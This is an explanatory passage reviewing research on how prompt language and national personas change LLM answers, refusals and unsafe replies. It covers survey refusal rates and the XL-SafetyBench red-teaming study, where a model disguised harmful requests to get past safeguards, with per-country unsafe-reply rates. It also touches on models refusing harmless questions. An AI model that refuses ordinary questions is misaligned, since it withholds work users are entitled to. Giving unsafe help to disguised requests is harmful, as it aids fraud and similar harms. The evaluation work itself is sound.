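The language of a question can affect whether a model answers. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked GPT-4 for a human's perspective, it gave usable answers to 92% of prompts in Japanese but only 36% in Persian. Their data also allow a comparison of language and persona on the same harmless questions. In English, GPT-4 gave usable answers 91% of the time with no country named and 96% with a national persona. Averaged over the native languages, the rates were 75% and 82%. Switching to the native language therefore lowered GPT-4's rate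 more than adding a persona raised it. GPT-3.5, by contrast, had its highest rate (80%) when the native language and persona were combined. The unusable answers included replies that misread the question or didn't fit the scale, as well as refusals.

In Veselovsky and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o declined 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when the prompt gave no cultural context. It declined somewhat fewer when asked in the local language. This caution is reasonable because nobody can tell from an English sentence which city its writer lives in. Stating the country removes the reason to decline, just as a persona removes the objection that an AI has no feelings.

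In a small test posted to an online forum in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a question that asked it to rate topics in all 20 Hindi samples. The refusals were consistent, but samples of one question are little evidence of how the model treats Hindi in general, because the wording of the translation could have caused them.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has separate tests of harmful requests for ten countries, each written in a main language of the country. One South Korean request, which a translated English test would not include, concerns fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a large deposit instead of monthly rent. The researchers had a model disguise each request to get past safeguards, for a total of 450 prompts per country. A judge model then counted the replies that gave at least some unsafe help. The table shows five of the ten countries.

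| Unsafe replies | UAE | Japan | South Korea | Türkiye | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.8% | 58.0% | 45.3% | 33.8% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.7% | 75.8% | 69.3% | 52.4% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.4% | 38.9% | 61.8% | 30.9% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 62.4% | 74.2% | 32.0% | 29.1% |

All four models did worst on the prompts for the United Arab Emirates. GPT-5.4 gave fewer unsafe replies to the Turkish prompts than to the American ones, so English was not always the safest language. It also did much worse in Japanese than in Turkish. Neither result would be expected if safety training simply worked best in English and less well in languages with less training text.

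These figures don't isolate the effect of language, because each country has its own requests. The Emirati requests might be easier to disguise, or harder for a model with little knowledge of local law to recognise as harmful. The disguises may also vary in quality, since the researchers kept only prompts that had already worked against another model. This selection also makes the rates much higher than ordinary users' requests would produce. The judge model agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of a sample of replies.

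A low rate of unsafe replies can also mean that a model did not understand the request. Choi and colleagues count irrelevant and incoherent replies separately from unsafe ones. Among 27 local models, those with fewer unsafe replies tended to give many more irrelevant or incoherent ones (a correlation of −0.81). This can distort comparisons between languages, because a model that barely understands Turkish will look safe when prompted in it.

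Neither *XL-SafetyBench* nor *PowerBench* varies persona and language on the same harmful requests. The first assigns no national persona, and the second gives the nationality to the user instead of the model. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn vary both on the same questions, but only in a survey, and their results may not apply to harmful requests. A persona prompt in English affects values more than asking in the native language does, but language could matter more for refusals if safety training covers some languages better than others.

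### Which method suits which purpose?

The English persona is the best default for simulating how countries differ on a survey, and it needs no translation. Researchers studying a single country should also try the persona in the native language, particularly for countries such as India and Turkey, where English personas did badly. They then need human data to tell which version is better, because the results so far don't reliably predict which one will be.

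A company whose customers write in Turkish can't switch them to English, so the useful comparison for its chatbot is between Turkish alone and Turkish with the country named. Naming the country improved the match with local values in all 11 countries that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn studied. For facts about daily life, telling the model where the user lives may be enough, without a persona. For stories and other open-ended writing, the same cue can make the results more clichéd. Steering is a promising alternative there for developers who can modify the model and accept some loss of accuracy.

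Native-language prompts that don't name a country simulate a population poorly, but they are the right way to find out what ordinary users receive. An audit that names the country in every prompt would make a model look better adapted to its users than it is. Safety tests also need to use the languages people will write in, and to compare languages, the requests must mean the same thing in each.
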